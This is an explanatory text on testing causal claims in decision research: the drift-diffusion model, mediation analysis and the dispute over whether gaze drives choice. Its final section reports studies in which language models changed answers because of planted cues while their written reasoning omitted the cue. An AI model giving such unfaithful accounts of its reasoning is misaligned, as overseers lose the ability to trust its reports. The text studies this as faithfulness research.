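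Lee and colleagues suggest that low probabilities, rather than high numbers, stood out for these two groups. Gambles with especially high prizes usually had especially low probabilities too. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it reveals a weakness in the manipulation. To make the prize stand out in the example above while keeping both gambles worth €18, an experimenter could offer a 60% chance of €30 and a 20% chance of €90, but this changes both probabilities as well. People who overweight small chances might respond to that change even if they never compared prizes or probabilities separately.

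### The drift-diffusion model

Lee and colleagues also used the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain performance in memory tasks. Psychologists now use it for many kinds of quick choice between two options. In the model, a person takes in noisy evidence, which pushes a running total up towards one response or down towards the other. When the total reaches a boundary, the person makes that response. The model has four main parameters:

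| Parameter | What it stands for | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate, v | How fast evidence builds up, on average | Making the options easier or harder to tell apart |
| Boundary separation, a | How much evidence the person waits for | Asking for speed or for accuracy |
| Starting point, z | A leaning towards one response before any evidence arrives | Rewarding one response more |
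| Non-decision time, t₀ | Time spent taking in the options and making the movement | Making the movement harder |

Suppose the total starts halfway between the boundaries, and the noise alone would spread it out with a standard deviation of 1 after one second. Then:

probability of a correct response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−av))

mean response time = (a ÷ 2v) × (2 × probability correct − 1) + t₀

These formulas show why researchers need both accuracy and response times:

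| | Correct responses | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| v = 1, a = 2, t₀ = 0.3 seconds | 88% | 1.06 seconds |
| Drift rate halved | 73% | 1.22 seconds |
| Boundary separation halved | 73% | 0.53 seconds |
| Non-decision time raised to 0.5 seconds | 88% | 1.26 seconds |

Halving the drift rate lowers accuracy by the same amount as halving the boundary separation, but it slows responses, whereas halving the boundary separation speeds them up. A person who makes more errors might therefore be finding the task harder or waiting for less evidence, and response times help distinguish the two.

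Lee and colleagues built seven models of choices between gambles. Some made the drift rate depend on the difference in expected value, on the separate differences in prize and probability, or on both. Others added an effect of salience on the drift rate, and one used the subjective value of money. In a recovery test, their method identified the model that had generated the data for 76% to 99% of simulated people, depending on the model.

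Across all participants, the best model used expected value, the separate attributes and salience. Among the risk-neutral men, models that compared only overall values did better than those that also compared attributes, but salience still seemed to matter. None of the seven models allowed for people overweighting small probabilities, so the comparison could not rule out that explanation.

Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* that the standard models apply only to decisions made through a single, uninterrupted build-up of evidence. Someone who compares two minimum gains, then two probabilities, and then stops does not decide this way. Software will still estimate a drift rate from that person's choices, but that rate may not correspond to anything the person did.

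### Does each manipulation change only its own parameter?

If the parameters mean what their names suggest, making a task harder should lower the drift rate, which represents the quality of the evidence, and leave the other three parameters unchanged. Psychologists call this selective influence. In a review of the model, Ratcliff and McKoon reported that difficulty affected the drift rate, and that instructions to be fast or accurate affected how much evidence people required. Changing how often each response was correct affected both the starting point and the drift rate.

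Andreas Voss, Klaus Rothermund and Jochen Voss tested all four parameters in 2004, in work that Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, describe as one of the earliest systematic validations. In their first experiment, 36 students judged whether a square contained more orange or more blue pixels. The standard version had a 53:47 split and a limit of 1.5 seconds. In the other three versions, the researchers made the split closer (51.5:48.5), asked for accuracy and doubled the time limit, or made the students use one finger for both keys. Bold figures differ reliably from the standard version:

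| | Standard | Closer split | Accuracy | One finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift rate, orange squares | 0.89 | **0.46** | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Drift rate, blue squares | 1.03 | **0.57** | 1.18 | **1.41** |
| Boundary separation | 1.18 | 1.19 | **1.37** | 1.16 |
| Starting point (0.5 is halfway) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | **0.56** |
| Non-decision time, seconds | 0.47 | 0.47 | **0.52** | **0.73** |

Every manipulation changed its intended parameter, but only the closer split changed no others. Asking for accuracy also added 0.05 seconds to non-decision time, which the researchers thought reasonable because people in less of a hurry may press the key more slowly. They could not easily explain why using one finger changed the starting point and the drift rate for blue squares.

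A second experiment, with 24 students, tested the starting point by rewarding one colour more than the other. A correct answer for the favoured colour earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5, while a correct answer for the other colour earned 5 and a wrong one lost 10. The starting point was 0.54 of the way towards the orange boundary when orange was favoured and 0.44 when blue was. No other parameter differed reliably between the groups, though with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

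Estimates of non-decision time are longer under accuracy instructions, either because the instructions really lengthen it or because the fitting method counts some of the time people spend gathering evidence as non-decision time. Lerche and Voss, in *Speed–accuracy manipulations and diffusion modeling*, tested the fitting method on data simulated with typical parameter values. It did not seem to produce this error, so they attributed the longer estimates to the manipulation. But the simulated data followed the diffusion model exactly, so the method could still produce the error with data from real people.

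### Asking for speed

*The Hare and the Tortoise* (Rae, Heathcote and colleagues, 2014) tested the cause of the trade-off between speed and accuracy by stressing speed in an experiment on judging brightness. People waited for less evidence, as expected, but the evidence was also of lower quality. In the model's terms, both the boundary separation and the drift rate fell. Researchers had long explained the trade-off entirely by how much evidence people wait for, and had used this explanation as a benchmark for new models of decision making.

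Two leading models and a test that used neither model all gave this result. Using the models, Rae and colleagues found the same pattern in a task about recognising words from memory and in older data on telling words from non-words. Because the pattern appeared across different models and tasks, an error in one fitting method is unlikely to explain it. Dutilh and colleagues suggest that people who want to be accurate may also try harder.

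Deadlines are commonly used to test whether a decision strategy is demanding, but the results can be ambiguous. If people pick the gamble with the higher expected value less often when they have to hurry, they may be stopping before they have finished, as they would if the strategy were demanding, or they may be reading the figures less carefully from the start.

### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

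Dutilh and colleagues then asked whether experts could tell what an experimenter had changed from choices and response times alone. Twenty students judged whether a cloud of 120 dots was drifting left or right. In easy trials 20% of the dots moved together, and in hard trials 10% did. The rest jumped about at random. In some blocks the students had to be accurate, and in others they saw a warning if they took more than 0.8 seconds. In some blocks, one direction was twice as common as the other.

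The instructions had a large effect. When the researchers asked for speed, students got 75% of the hard trials right and took 0.52 seconds on average. When the researchers asked for accuracy, students got 86% right and took 0.75 seconds.

From these trials, the researchers built 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions that differed in ease, caution, bias, some combination of these, or not at all. For each data set, seventeen teams of modellers then judged which condition, if either, was higher in ease, caution, bias and non-decision time. Each team used a different method and gave 56 answers.

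On average, the teams got 71% of the answers right, and the best team got 84%. But a team that always answered "no difference" would have scored 52%, because that was the correct answer in 29 of the 56 cases. Two teams used only summary figures, such as average accuracy, and rules of thumb from their experience with models. They did about as well as the teams that fitted a diffusion model.

Many of the errors followed a pattern. When only caution had changed, teams using diffusion models tended to also report a change in non-decision time, while teams using the linear ballistic accumulator, a related model in which evidence for each response builds up separately, tended to also report one in ease. Most teams also missed the change in bias in three data sets, but they were probably not at fault, because the students had shown no sign of bias when they were trying to be accurate.

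These errors might not all be errors. The scoring assumed that asking for accuracy changes only caution, which is what Rae and colleagues had disputed. Dutilh and colleagues therefore scored the answers again under two other assumptions:

| What asking for accuracy changes | Simple diffusion models | Full diffusion models | Linear ballistic accumulator | Summary figures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
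| Caution only | 74% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Caution and ease (11 data sets) | 78% | 77% | 76% | 84% |
| Caution and non-decision time | 83% | 78% | 56% | 66% |

The ranking of the methods depends on how the instructions actually affected the students, which the study provides no independent way to check. A failed test of selective influence does not show whether the model or the manipulation is at fault, and the same problem arises when a theory is tested together with its linking assumption.

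The task itself may have contributed to the effect on non-decision time. In standard diffusion models, evidence arrives at a constant average rate, but people may need about 400 milliseconds to form a full impression of which way a cloud of dots is moving. When researchers refitted these data with a model in which the rate rises gradually, most of the effect on non-decision time disappeared. Drift rates were still lower under speed instructions, which further supports Rae and colleagues.

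### Why measuring a step does not show that it matters

A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. If a deadline makes people read fewer figures, and reading fewer figures makes them choose differently, reading is a mediator. Gaze records and spoken thoughts can show that a deadline changes such a step, but not that the step changes the choice.

Suppose an experimenter gives a deadline to half of the participants, picked at random. The deadline cuts the number of figures they read from 12 to 8. Among people with the same deadline, those who read one more figure pick the higher expected value 3 percentage points more often. A standard analysis multiplies the two effects:

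effect through reading = −4 figures × 3 points per figure = −12 points

The experimenter randomised only the deadline, not how much people read. People who like arithmetic may both read more and choose better, so the 3 points per figure may not come from reading alone. If the deadline lowers these choices by 12 points in total, an effect of 3 points per figure would mean that reading accounts for all of it. If reading one more figure really adds only 1 point, reading accounts for 4 of the 12 points, and the deadline must cause the other 8 in another way, perhaps by making people hurry their calculations.

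To properly measure the effect of reading, the experimenter can directly change how much people read. With no deadline, half of the participants, again chosen at random, could open 12 boxes and the other half only 8. Liking arithmetic would then not affect how much anyone read. The experimenter could also keep the deadline but make everyone read all the figures first. If the deadline works only by reducing how much people read, its effect should then disappear.

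Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, recommend experiments for this purpose but warn that experiments cannot remove every threat. For example, changing the mediator may also change something else. People allowed to open only 8 boxes might plan their search more carefully than people who run out of time after 8, so the two groups would read the same amount in different ways.

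Differences between people cause another problem, even in perfect experiments. Suppose the deadline makes half of the participants read 8 fewer figures, but these people choose the same way however much they read. The other half read as much as before, and each extra figure would improve their choices by 6 points. On average, the deadline cuts reading by 4 figures, and each extra figure would improve choices by 3 points. Multiplying the averages again gives 12 points, yet the deadline doesn't change anyone's choice through reading. To detect this, the experimenter would need to test both effects in the same people.

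Rohrer and colleagues (2022) argue that a single study, let alone a single statistical analysis, can rarely settle how a process works. A series of experiments that change the deadline, the amount people can read and the time they have for calculation would be more persuasive than one experiment with a more elaborate analysis.

### When people adapt to the change

When an experimenter removes a proposed cause, people may use other information in its place. Suppose an experimenter hides the floor area of every home and people go on choosing the same ones. They may never have cared about size, or they may now be judging it by the number of bedrooms. The same could happen with gambles. Lee and colleagues note that larger prizes often come with lower probabilities, so a person who can't see the probabilities might guess them from the prizes.

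Experimenters can address this by blocking the other route as well. If every home has three bedrooms and people still choose as they did before, size becomes a much less likely cause. But experimenters can block only the routes they think of, so an unchanged choice is usually weaker evidence against a proposed cause than a changed choice is for it.

The manipulation may also cause people to adopt a new strategy. Someone who normally takes ten seconds to multiply and add might switch to the priority heuristic when she has only three. Her choices would then fit the heuristic, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that she always uses it.

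Sometimes a better design can prevent the switch. Dutilh and colleagues mixed easy and hard trials at random within each block, so that students could not decide in advance to be more cautious on hard trials. If the easy and hard trials had been in separate blocks, changing the difficulty might also have changed how much evidence the students waited for.

An experimenter can't hide a deadline in this way, but can record how people search. If people switch from multiplying to comparing the gambles figure by figure, rather than just working faster, the order in which they look at the figures should change. Testing several deadlines would also help. People who run out of time are likely to get gradually worse as the limit shortens, whereas a switch in method may suddenly change which gambles they prefer.

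A switch doesn't make the original explanation false. Woodward points out that a causal generalisation can hold within some range of conditions and fail outside it, and that some hold over wider ranges than others. "She multiplies and adds" might be true of this person when she has ten seconds or more and false when she has three. The experimenter can find where it stops being true only by testing the times in between.

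## A disputed case: does looking at an option make people choose it?

The eye-tracking experiment by Stewart and colleagues left open whether people chose a gamble because they had looked at it more often. Looking at an option may make people prefer it, or they may look at it because they already prefer it. Researchers have tried to settle the question, often by studying choices between snacks, with gaze records, models fitted to choices and response times, and experiments that steer attention.

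### Choosing between snacks

*Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) reports an experiment with 39 students who were asked to arrive hungry. The students rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat each one. They then made 100 choices between two snacks they had not rated negatively, while an eye tracker recorded which one they were looking at. At the end, they ate the snack they had chosen on one randomly selected trial.

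Liking a snack might make someone both look at it longer and choose it, so the researchers used the students' separate ratings to compare choices between pairs with the same difference in rating. The students still tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last. Students who more often looked left first also chose the left snack more often, with a correlation of 0.38.

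Liking a snack seemed to have little effect on where people looked or for how long. People were as likely to look first at the worse snack as at the better one, and their looks in the middle of a trial were not reliably longer for snacks with higher ratings. Those middle looks did last slightly longer, by about 11 milliseconds, for each point by which the snack was rated above its rival.

### A model in which looking adds evidence

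Krajbich, Armel and Rangel explained these results with the attentional drift-diffusion model, which adds gaze to the drift-diffusion model. The running total of evidence starts at 0, and the boundaries are +1 for the left snack and −1 for the right. In each millisecond spent looking at the left snack, the total changes by:

d(V_left − θV_right) + noise

In each millisecond spent looking at the right snack, it changes by:

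d(θV_left − V_right) + noise

V is a snack's value, taken from the ratings, and d sets how fast evidence builds up. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the snack the person isn't looking at counts. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference.

The best fit to half of the trials, pooled across students, had a d of 0.0002, a θ of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per millisecond. With that θ, the snack out of view counted for only 30% of its value. When the researchers fitted each student separately, θ averaged 0.52, so gaze had a weaker effect.

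Suppose someone looks at the left snack for half a second. With the pooled values, the effect depends on how much the person likes the two snacks:

| | Both snacks rated 2 | Both snacks rated 8 |
|---|---|---|
| V_left − θV_right | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 8 − 2.4 = 5.6 |
| Average change per millisecond | 0.00028 | 0.00112 |
| Average change in half a second | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The same look takes the total 14% of the way to the left boundary in one case and 56% in the other. Noise over half a second has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so it will often swamp the first change but less often the second. In general, the average change while looking left exceeds the average change while looking right by:

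d(1 − θ)(V_left + V_right)

The effect of gaze is therefore multiplicative: it is proportional to the total value of the two snacks. In an additive model, the snack being looked at would get the same bonus however much the person liked it.

Smith and Krajbich reported evidence for the multiplicative version in *Gaze Amplifies Value in Decision Making* (2019). In all six eye-tracking studies they examined, the total value of the options affected how long people took to choose, and in most it also affected the correlation between gaze and choice. The attentional model explains why people choose faster between two things they like. *Attention as a source of overall value effects in diffusion models* points out that the standard model needs an extra assumption to explain this, such as noise that varies with total value.

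These findings don't establish whether looking at an option makes people choose it or whether people look longer at the option they already favour. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel also tried a model in which gaze had no effect on the evidence and people looked longer at whichever snack the evidence favoured. It reproduced the link between looking time and choice only by generating too many separate looks. They described this comparison as exploratory and accepted that their data could not establish that looking affects choice.

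In *Attention and Choice Across Domains*, Smith and Krajbich (2018) found similar links between gaze and choice when students chose between foods, gambles on foods, gambles for money, and ways of sharing money with someone else. Students with a strong link in one task tended to have a strong link in the others. This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a habit of looking at one's choice before pressing the key could be just as consistent across tasks.

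### Experiments that steer attention

If looking affects choice, steering attention towards an option should make people choose it more often. Experimenters have steered attention by showing one option for longer, using cues that draw the eyes to one side, and interrupting people while they look at a particular option. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Bhatnagar and Orquin, which found that such manipulations typically move choices by only 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split.

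The attentional model can imply a much larger effect. If someone switches quickly between two snacks, both rated 5, and spends 60% of the time looking at the left one, the model with the pooled values predicts that they will choose it about 67% of the time. Even with a θ of 0.52, it predicts about 62%. With the pooled values, a shift of only 3 points would mean that the person divided their time about 52 to 48. Either the manipulations barely change how people divide their attention, or the fitted model overstates the effect of attention. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that the model may overstate it by treating looks that follow a decision as if they had helped to cause it.

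The effects are also hard to interpret because each manipulation may change something besides attention. Showing a snack for longer gives people more time to take in information about it, and may also change how they decide. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) point out in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices* that showing options one after the other encourages people to judge each separately instead of comparing them. If people can answer only after a fixed time, they may also have decided before the last picture appears.

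Interrupting people avoids some of these problems, because both options stay available. In two experiments, *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* tracked people's eyes and timed the prompt to choose so that they were almost always looking at a target option when it came. People valued 100 points for sure as much as a 50% chance of 283 points when the target was the safe option, and as much as a 50% chance of 266 points when it was the risky one. The shift appeared even when the two kinds of trial were mixed, so it can't have come from a lasting change in people's attitude to risk.

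But with this method, the experimenter controls when people are interrupted, not where they look. Suppose someone's preference wavers and their gaze follows it. A program that waits until they look at the risky option will tend to interrupt them when they are leaning towards it, even if looking has no effect on their choice. In Woodward's terms, the experimenter does not fully control the proposed cause. The method also doesn't always work. Newell and Le Pelley reported in 2018 that it could bias perceptual judgements but not complex moral ones.

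Cues raise a different problem, because something that draws the eyes to the left may also prepare the hand to press the left key. Pleskac and colleagues (2023), in *Attention biases preferential choice by enhancing an option's value*, manipulated attention while people chose what they preferred and while they made a matching perceptual judgement. Attention had a larger effect on the preferences. A bias towards one key should have affected both tasks about equally, so this is some of the better evidence that attention acts on value. It would be stronger if people were equally sure of their answers in the two tasks, since uncertain answers are easier to sway.

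Other attempts to influence choice by directing gaze have failed. Nittono and Wada reported in 2009 that shifting people's gaze did not affect their preferences among graphic patterns. In the second of two experiments on gambles, Eum and colleagues varied whether people began each trial looking at the left, centre or right of the screen. Overall, people looked more at the gamble on the right but did not tend to choose it more. Eum and colleagues took this as a hint that attention may matter less in these risky choices than elsewhere.

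The causal role of attention is still actively contested. In a 2021 critique, Mormann and Russo questioned whether attention increases the value of an option at all. An experiment that makes people look at an option for longer, and finds that they choose it more often, does not answer that question by itself. Someone who sees a snack for longer may choose it more often because they have learned more about it, or simply because they are readier to press the key on that side.

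### Two neglected predictions

Zylberberg and two colleagues looked for ways the original gaze records could have contradicted the model, and derived two predictions that earlier tests had mostly overlooked. One of the colleagues, Krajbich, had led the work that introduced the model.

If gaze matters more when both snacks are valuable, the last look should predict the choice better for a pair rated 8 and 8 than for a pair rated 2 and 2. In a test on four data sets from the food-choice task, the link between the last look and the choice either weakened or showed no reliable change as the pair's total value rose. Ting and Gluth had reported a similar result in 2025.

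This seems to conflict with the 2019 evidence that gaze amplifies value. Four of the six studies in that paper have the same participant numbers as these four, so they are probably the same studies. But the earlier analysis concerned total looking time, while the new one concerns only the last look. Gaze could still amplify value if the last look mostly reflects something else.

The other prediction concerns choices that contradict the ratings. Suppose the left snack has a rating of 6 and the right one a rating of 4. With the pooled values and quick switching between the snacks, the model gives roughly these figures:

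| Share of time spent looking at the lower-rated snack | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 70% | 52% |

People who choose the lower-rated snack have therefore probably spent a lot of time looking at it, whereas choosing the higher-rated snack depends less on gaze. If all three gaze patterns are equally common, the chosen snack will have had about 62% of the looking time when the choice contradicts the ratings, but only 54% when it agrees with them.

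Zylberberg and colleagues simulated the attentional model and found a clear difference of this kind between choices that agreed with the ratings and choices that contradicted them. In data from six studies, they found no reliable difference. One of the studies asked people to pick the snack they preferred on some trials and the one they liked less on others, and the result was the same for both.

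Failing to find a difference is usually weak evidence that there is none, but it is stronger evidence here because the model predicts a sizeable difference and the result held across several laboratories' data. Noisy ratings could still hide the difference, since a choice that contradicts someone's earlier rating may match what they want now. But versions of the model in which the evidence or the snacks' values varied randomly between trials did no better. An additive model doesn't inherently make the prediction about total value, but its prediction about contradictory choices was still wrong. Two models in which people direct their gaze to decide efficiently also failed.

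### Looking after deciding

Zylberberg and colleagues propose a rival, the post-decision gaze model, which reverses the direction of cause:

1. The person builds up evidence about which snack is better. Where they look makes no difference.
2. The evidence reaches a boundary, and the person silently commits to a choice.
3. Their eyes move to the chosen snack, unless they are already on it, and stay there.
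4. Their hand presses the key, usually after the eyes have moved.

Suppose a person is equally likely to be looking at either snack when they decide between them. On 60% of trials, their eyes reach the chosen snack before their hand registers the choice, so their last look is always at that snack. On the other 40%, the last look is at the chosen snack half the time. The last look will therefore match the choice on 60% + 20% = 80% of trials, even though looking has no influence on the choice.

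That percentage doesn't depend on how much the person likes the snacks or on whether the choice agrees with the ratings, so the model correctly predicts both of the neglected results. It also reproduces the gaze cascade, the tendency for people to look more and more at the option they are about to choose. In the model, the person's eyes jump to the chosen snack at a single moment in each trial, but the time between the jump and the key press varies, so the proportion of looks at the chosen snack rises gradually when averaged over many trials.

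The model predicts the shape of the gaze cascade but not its size. The researchers fitted the model to choices and response times without using any gaze data, which is why they call the cascade a prediction. But they also had to set the delay before the eyes move, and they chose one that made the model match the observed size of the effects.

A further test checked whether looks at the chosen snack keep increasing after the key press, as they should if some people press the key while their eyes are still moving towards that snack. For most people, these looks did increase over the next 200 milliseconds. This is harder for an attentional model to explain, because the decision is over by then and the model needs a separate reason for the increase. However, in the original task a yellow box appeared around the chosen snack at the key press, and it might have attracted people's eyes.

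The model could also explain an experiment in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020). People looked more at the better snack when they had to pick the one they liked, and more at the worse snack when they had to pick the one they disliked. Sepulveda and colleagues concluded that attention serves whatever goal the task sets. Zylberberg and colleagues don't rule that out, but suggest that people may just look at the snack they are about to pick.

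Some of the evidence does not fit the model. The difference in looking time between the two snacks predicts people's choices better than it predicts choices in the model. Also, when people looked only two or three times before choosing, they were more likely to choose the snack they looked at first if that first look was longer. In the model, this link exists only if the person commits during the first look, so there should be no such link once they have looked at the other snack.

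Gaze and choice must therefore be linked before people commit, but this alone doesn't show that the attentional model is right. In the simulations, the length of a look didn't depend on the snack's value. If people look longer at a snack they are starting to like, first looks would predict choices even if looking had no effect on choice. Eum and colleagues found something like this in their second experiment, where first looks lasted longer when the gamble was worth more.

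The manipulation experiments are better evidence against a purely post-decision account. If gaze only follows the decision, steering attention beforehand should not affect choices. Choices shifted by a small average of 2 to 4 points, which the account can explain only if the manipulations changed something besides attention.

Zylberberg and colleagues tested a compromise model in which gaze affects the evidence and then moves to the chosen snack once the person has committed to it. This model explained the last look better than the attentional model alone. But it still predicted too large a difference in looking time for choices that contradict the ratings, and too weak a link between the first look and the choice.

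### Objections and repairs

In a review that eLife published alongside the paper, one reviewer objected to the delays in the post-decision model. In the model, the eyes take 0.35 seconds on average to move after the person commits, whereas the delay is about 0.1 seconds in monkeys trained to report decisions with their eyes. The reviewer also thought it unrealistic for a single commitment to trigger both eye and hand movements, which rely on different brain areas. Some of the model's post-decision time may be spent on another decision, about how to act.

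Zylberberg and colleagues replied that the fitted delays probably include things such as wandering attention. When they repeated their simulations with a range of delays, the size of the effects changed, but the chosen snack always received more looking time, and by a similar amount whether or not the choice contradicted the ratings. This answers the worry about exact timings well, but it doesn't establish the model's central claim that people have finished deciding when their eyes move.

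The model also has to assume that evidence is noisier when both snacks are valuable to explain why people choose faster between them. This assumption has some support, because brain cells respond more variably when they respond more strongly. But extra noise should make people less accurate, and they are more accurate when both options are valuable. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people try harder when more is at stake. The attentional model explains the faster choices without these extra assumptions.

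Another reviewer, from Gluth's research group, proposed the group's own theory of how people search for information. According to the reviewer, it correctly predicts that the difference in looking time is the same whether or not a choice contradicts the ratings, but wrongly predicts that the last look has a slightly stronger effect when values are high. Zylberberg and colleagues fitted a version of the theory and found that it made the same wrong prediction about contradictory choices as the attentional model. They left this result out of the paper because more realistic assumptions about how long people look might change it.

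Eum and colleagues, who include Rangel from the original team, revised the attentional model after testing it on losses. Suppose two gambles are each worth −8 and θ = 0.3. Under the original model, while someone looks at the left gamble, V_left − θV_right is −8 + 2.4 = −5.6, so the evidence moves towards the right. People should therefore tend to choose the gamble they are not looking at. In Eum and colleagues' two experiments, however, people favoured the gamble they had looked at longer or last, about as strongly for losses as for gains.

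They conclude that attention can't be multiplying raw gains and losses. In their preferred version, people measure each gamble against the range on offer. If the worst gamble is worth −10 and the best is worth 0, −8 counts as 0.2. All values are then at least zero, so looking at a gamble again makes people more likely to choose it. Looking also adds a fixed bonus, whatever the gamble's value.

The post-decision model predicts the same result more simply, because people's eyes would move to the gamble they have chosen whether it is a gain or a loss. But Eum and colleagues compared only models in which attention affects the evidence. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the original model but much weaker evidence for the repaired one. The repaired model also keeps a multiplicative effect on rescaled values, so it may still explain the last look poorly.

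### What both sides can accept

The two papers from 2026 agree that the original formula is wrong as it stands. Eum and colleagues reject it for losses, and Zylberberg and colleagues find that it makes two wrong predictions even for snacks people like. Neither paper denies that attention could influence a choice. Zylberberg and colleagues say it may do so early in a decision, and they conclude that gaze before the key press probably reflects both the decision and what follows it.

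Someone's last look before a choice is therefore poor evidence of why they made it, and a value of θ estimated from whole trials may mix two different processes. Earlier looks are more informative, but researchers still need to steer them to find out whether they affect the choice. The most useful experiment would steer attention at different times before people commit and measure how much this changed the share of time they spent looking at each option.

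Zylberberg and colleagues suggest another test. In many versions of the snack task, the rejected snack vanishes as soon as people press the key, so they may look last at the chosen one because they know the other is about to disappear. If the chosen snack vanished instead, people who still looked at it last would be doing so for some other reason.

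## Language models' accounts of their own decisions

Researchers can steer a person's gaze, but they can't replace one thought with another in the middle of a decision. They can do something close to that with a language model by rewriting a sentence of its reasoning, copying part of its internal state from one run to another, or training it to have a preference whose strength they choose. They can then check whether the reasons the model writes match the cause they controlled.

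A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. It generates text one token at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to give the model a new skill or behavior.

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace can affect the answer, because the model predicts each new token from all the text before it. But the network also does a lot of calculation that never appears as text, and the answer may come from that instead. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer.

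### Why a convincing reason may not be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because people who need the explanation don't know how the model reached its answer and so have nothing to compare it with.

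An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

Plausible explanations may be faithful more often than implausible ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in a small sample, partly because larger models tended to do better on both. But this correlation doesn't establish whether a particular convincing explanation is faithful.

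A proper test of an explanation must be able to prove it wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) connects this requirement to Woodward's interventionist theory. It also cites a 2018 finding that some methods for explaining a network gave the same output after researchers replaced its parameters with random numbers, so those methods can't have been explaining anything the network had learned.

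Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation has to leave something out. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample.

### Adding a cue to the question

The simplest tests change what the model reads:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
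2. Ask it again with a cue that favours another option, such as a remark that a famous professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how many of their traces acknowledge the cue.

If 100 answers switch and the cue is acknowledged in 25 of their traces, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. Nisbett and Wilson ran a similar test with people choosing between pairs of stockings. The order of the pairs affected people's choices, but nobody mentioned the order.

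Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in 2023. Models justified their biased answers without acknowledging the bias, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues in as few as 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

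Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which answered 498 questions with six kinds of cue, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information obtained unethically. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the models acknowledged the cues at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) indicates that the way a cue is presented matters too. A model's rate on one set of cues is therefore a poor guide to how often it would acknowledge others.

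If a model switches its answer when a cue is added and its trace doesn't mention the cue, that is good evidence that the trace left out a cause, provided that the cue caused the switch. Models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some answers would have changed without the cue, and in those cases omitting it from the trace would be correct. Researchers can estimate how often answers change without the cue by asking the original question twice.

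An acknowledged cue is harder to interpret, because a model could mention it as a likely influence simply because it is in the prompt, without any special information about what changed the answer. The test also covers only the cause that the researchers planted, so a trace that omits the professor's opinion might still be accurate about everything else.

### Planting an error in the trace

A second kind of test changes the trace but not the question. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and removed steps to see whether models needed the missing parts to reach their answers. Jia and Mu instead took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error in one step, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. If the model then gave a wrong answer, they counted the error as carried through.

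They collected 21,238 such continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model:

| Type of question | Correct answers before tampering | Errors carried through |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The trace seemed to matter more when the questions were harder. One likely reason is that a model can solve an easy problem again from the question, whatever its trace says. But the researchers had changed numbers only in the school maths problems and had inserted false statements in the others, so they tried both kinds of error on easy and hard arithmetic:

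| | School maths problems | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error did more damage in harder problems. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. This average over all their tasks doesn't show how much more harmful a wrong number was than a false statement in hard arithmetic. The rate at which errors were carried through in hard reasoning problems also looks too high. Two people who checked a random sample by hand put it at 24%, against 44% by the original scoring. Their check didn't change the order of the three types of question.

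If an error in the trace doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the error or noticed and corrected it. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" is using its trace, though its answer stays the same. Jia and Mu asked another language model to separate these cases, but the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for reasoning, carried only 16.8% of errors in the hard reasoning problems through to its answer. This may be because it checked its work more, so the low rate doesn't mean its traces are less faithful.

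Researchers can also measure the model's confidence, which may fall even if its answer stays the same. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculated how far the correct answer was ahead of the best wrong answer in the model's predictions:

confidence lost = 100 × (lead with the original trace − lead with the corrupted trace) ÷ size of the original lead

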